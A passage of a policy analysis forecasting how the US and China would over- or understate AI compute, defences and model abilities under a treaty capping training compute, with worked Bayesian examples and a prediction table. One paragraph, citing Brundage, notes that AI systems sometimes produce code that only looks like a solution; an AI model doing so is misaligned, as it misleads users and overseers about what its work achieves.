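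Under an agreement that restricted military but not civilian AI, a state might not need to hide any computation. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the two uses are so alike that states can easily disguise military work as civilian. A state could then declare the correct total while giving a false account of what the computation was for.

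### Reading a denial

A's official claims can be wrong even if they fool nobody. If B expects A to understate its compute, B will adjust for that, as the listeners do in Kartik's model. This is a good reason to doubt that the errors would mislead rival governments, but the forecast is only about how A's claims differ from the truth.

A's denial that it has exceeded the cap shows how B might adjust. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is over the cap. Suppose also that states over the cap deny it 90% of the time, and states within the cap deny it 98% of the time. The other 2% might be bluffing to frighten a rival. In a thousand such cases, B would see:

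| A's statement | A over the cap | A within the cap | Share over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies a breach | 270 | 686 | 28% |
| Admits a breach | 30 | 14 | 68% |

The denial lowers B's estimate only from 30% to about 28%, because nearly every state issues one. An admission raises it to about 68%, which still leaves almost a one in three chance that A is bluffing. The result depends heavily on how common such bluffs are. If only 0.2% of compliant states falsely admitted a breach, an admission would raise B's estimate to about 96%.

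B would learn much more from an inspection than from A's denial. Suppose inspectors detect 60% of breaches and wrongly report a breach by 5% of compliant states. If A denies a breach and the inspectors then find nothing, B's estimate of the chance that A is in breach falls to about 14% (108 cases out of 760). This assumes that A's denial and the inspectors' result are unrelated. If the states that deny most firmly are also the best at hiding breaches, B should lower its estimate by less.

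B's discounting also hurts honest states, so they have a reason to admit inspectors or offer technical proof. Their willingness to do so would be better evidence than anything they declared.

### Strengths the cap does not count

A state under a cap on training compute still has plenty to boast about. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), of RAND, propose that the United States deter AI-related conflict by making its AI industry resilient and by developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Neither would count toward a compute cap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would first have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. A government can exaggerate its success at this for years without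 mentioning a training run.

Claims of this kind are hard for outsiders to check. B can test a public chatbot, but it can't easily find out how well A's air force has learned to use AI, or how quickly A's data centres would recover from a cyberattack. An inspector also wouldn't object if A claimed that its data centres would recover in an hour.

The United States and China may have little need for such boasts, however, because both have nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let either country safely invade or disarm the other. If he is right, each will continue to deter the other with missiles, which an AI treaty would not count, and exaggerated claims about AI would add little to its safety. His argument is stronger for invasion and nuclear attack than for limited threats such as cyberattacks, which nuclear weapons do not reliably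 deter, so exaggeration seems most likely for limited threats.

A more serious difficulty is that a state might want to look weak in every respect because it fears sabotage, as AI Frontiers suggests about China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some grounds for that fear with a simple game between the United States and China. Both would gain most economically by cooperating, but if they play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other. Under those conditions, boasting about any AI-related strength could attract an attack.

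But fear of sabotage affects some claims much more than others. B is more likely to attack if it believes A's project is about to succeed, and less likely to if it believes the attack would fail or A would hit back. Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, lists defences that could make an attack look pointless, including hardened buildings, spare capacity and concealment. A could therefore play down its progress and exaggerate its defences. Israel's decision to attack Iran shortly after Iran had lost its air defences suggests that claims about defences matter, provided the attacker can't see through them.

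The two claims cannot be fully separated. If A announces that it has put a data centre under a mountain, B will wonder what is inside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers an international ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines, partly because countries that suspect each other of secret projects could not rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain each other. Under such a ban, a country that boasted about a buried data centre would be admitting a breach.

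The forecast also applies only to limits on inputs. If a treaty capped capability itself, inspectors would measure the very strengths that A most wanted to advertise, so A's public claims about its models should err low.

### Leaders and followers

Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival feels insecure. A leader also has methods to protect, so it has two reasons to say less than it could. A follower has less to protect and may want to hide how far behind it is. Germany in 1935 and the Soviet Union in the late 1950s both exaggerated the strength of forces that were weaker than their rivals'.

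China, currently behind, might copy Khrushchev's boasts by hinting at a powerful unreleased model. A hint would be safer than a claim about a public model, which anyone could test. But Khrushchev's boasts helped justify an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind, and Chinese leaders might remember that. Mueller also suggests that China may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it. If so, it would gain little from a bluff that made the Americans hurry.

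Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would understate its AI rather than bluff. They think China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because, being behind, it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They expect American courts to hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore it, so China's declarations would be too low and America's about right.

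They are probably right that cheating would be harder to organise in the United States, where developers face lawsuits, journalists and employees who talk. Their case for China's intentions is weaker. It relies on China's record in trade and on German and Soviet violations, and they do not consider that some violations are much easier to see than others. In 1979 the Soviet Union gave roughly correct numbers for its missile launchers and bombers, which American satellites could count, but it kept its biological weapons programme secret for years. A Chinese declaration of chips in known data centres might be accurate for the same reason.

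Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, also expects the United States and China to behave differently. Democracies may publish test results to show restraint or attract allies, while authoritarian states, or any state betting on a temporary lead, may resist exposure. Companies do not currently fit this division neatly, since several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights while the strongest American developers keep theirs private. For Kreps to be right, an agreement would have to change that, perhaps by making Beijing treat openly published models as a security risk.

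A leader might refuse to join an agreement. Daley argues that a state expecting a large and lasting advantage from its lead would not want a rule requiring it to give warning of its training runs, although a follower might welcome one. If the leader stayed out, the penalties that encourage understatement would not apply to its claims.

### Developers and their governments

Mueller acknowledges a practical problem with his advice to the American government. Washington has little influence on public beliefs about AGI compared with companies and individuals who profit from high expectations. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) similarly predicts that commercial incentives will strongly affect how AI develops and spreads. If a minister repeats a developer's sales pitch, the official claim will be too high even if the minister would prefer to reassure B.

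Developers have a less obvious reason to understate some abilities. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, describes the "inability argument", which holds that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to do much harm. A developer making this argument wants regulators to believe that its model is bad at designing pathogens, for example, while telling customers that it is excellent at biology. Both claims could be true, but the developer benefits from exaggerating each a little. Brundage expected the argument to stop working soon as models improved.

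Commercial pressure on compute figures is less consistent. A developer that wants to look efficient will quote a low figure, as DeepSeek did when it gave only the cost of its final training run. One that wants to impress investors with its data centres will quote a high figure. Inspectors might therefore sometimes find fewer chips than a company advertised.

Companies and their own governments may contradict each other. When the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips, the head of Nvidia disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia stood to lose sales if Washington tightened its controls, and the White House wanted support for stricter enforcement.

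Under a treaty, the government would have to answer to inspectors for what its companies said, and it would probably try to control what they said. Lawfare observes that most businesses that make and use AI already have economic and political reasons to restrict what others can see. Governments would find it easier to persuade such companies to say less than to tone down their marketing. Public claims about commercial models might then stay as inflated as they are now, while announcements about training runs and unreleased models became rare.

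### Not knowing one's own models

A government may give a wrong answer because it cannot know the right one. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of methods for verifying AI agreements, models are improving faster than anyone's ability to test them. Brundage found in 2025 that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Testers with less time are likely to miss more abilities, so honest reports should tend to understate dangerous ones.

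Honest estimates of a model's abilities can also be too high. Brundage notes that AI systems sometimes produce something that looks like a solution to a coding problem instead of solving it. A developer that accepts such answers will overestimate how reliably its model works. So a developer could sincerely believe that its model was both better at ordinary work and less dangerous than it was.

Ignorance is a much better excuse for errors about capability than about compute. A developer pays for its chips and keeps records of their use, so it should know the size of a training run to within a small margin. If A declared a fifth of the compute it had used, B could reasonably suspect a lie, but if A's model turned out to have an ability that A had denied, B would need evidence that A had known about it.

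A government could avoid reporting some of a model's abilities by choosing not to test for them. It could also give inspectors a weaker model. MIRI thinks that secure hardware could catch this substitution but that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a wealthy state. Slower development under an agreement might let testing methods catch up, in which case a government's claim not to know about an ability would become less convincing the longer the agreement lasted.

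### Predicted errors by stage and audience

The predictions below apply if the United States and China, or two similar countries, agree to cap training compute. "High" confidence means that when a claim is wrong, the predicted direction of the error should be right about four times in five. "Medium" means about two times in three, and "low" means slightly more than half the time. No data on such an agreement exist, so these are judgements based on the historical cases and the incentives.

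| Stage | Kind of claim | Main audience | Leader | Follower | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, with allowances based on current holdings | Chips and computing capacity | Other negotiators | Too high | Too high | Medium |
| Negotiation, with one equal cap | Chips and computing capacity | Other negotiators | Too low | Little reason to err | Low |
| Cap in force | Declared training compute | Inspectors | Too low, mostly by omission | Too low, mostly by omission | High |
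| Cap in force | Defences, resilience and military use of AI | Rival armed forces | Slightly too high | Too high | Medium |
| Cap in force | Usefulness of released models | Customers and investors | Slightly too high | Slightly too high | Medium |
| Cap in force | Dangerous abilities | Inspectors and regulators | Too low, often honestly | Too low, often honestly | Medium |
| Cap in force | Unreleased models | Rival governments | Silence | Silence, with occasional bluffs | Medium for the leader, low for the follower |
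| Cap in force, with sabotage likely | Progress towards superintelligence | Rival governments | Too low, or silence | Too low, or silence | Low |
| Review of the cap | Safety of existing models | Other members | Too high | Too low | Low |
| After the agreement ends | AI capability in general | Rival governments | Displays, roughly accurate | Too high at first | Medium |

The prediction about declared compute deserves the most confidence because, once the allowances are fixed, fear of penalties, fear of attack and the wish to protect commercial secrets all discourage a high figure. The main pressure the other way is a developer's wish to impress investors, which affects advertisements more than formal declarations. The prediction would still fail if inspectors could count nearly all the chips, because governments would then have little to gain from a false figure. In that case, declarations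 might be as accurate as the Soviet one of 1979.

Confidence in the prediction about sabotage is low because it depends on a threat that no government has carried out against a rival great power's AI project. If A's leaders thought B would never dare to attack, they would lose that reason for modesty and might let their developers boast. If they thought an attack likely, even a claim about resilience might seem too risky to make. A's leaders may not know whether B would attack when they decide what to say, so two governments with equally strong AI could reasonably choose opposite policies.
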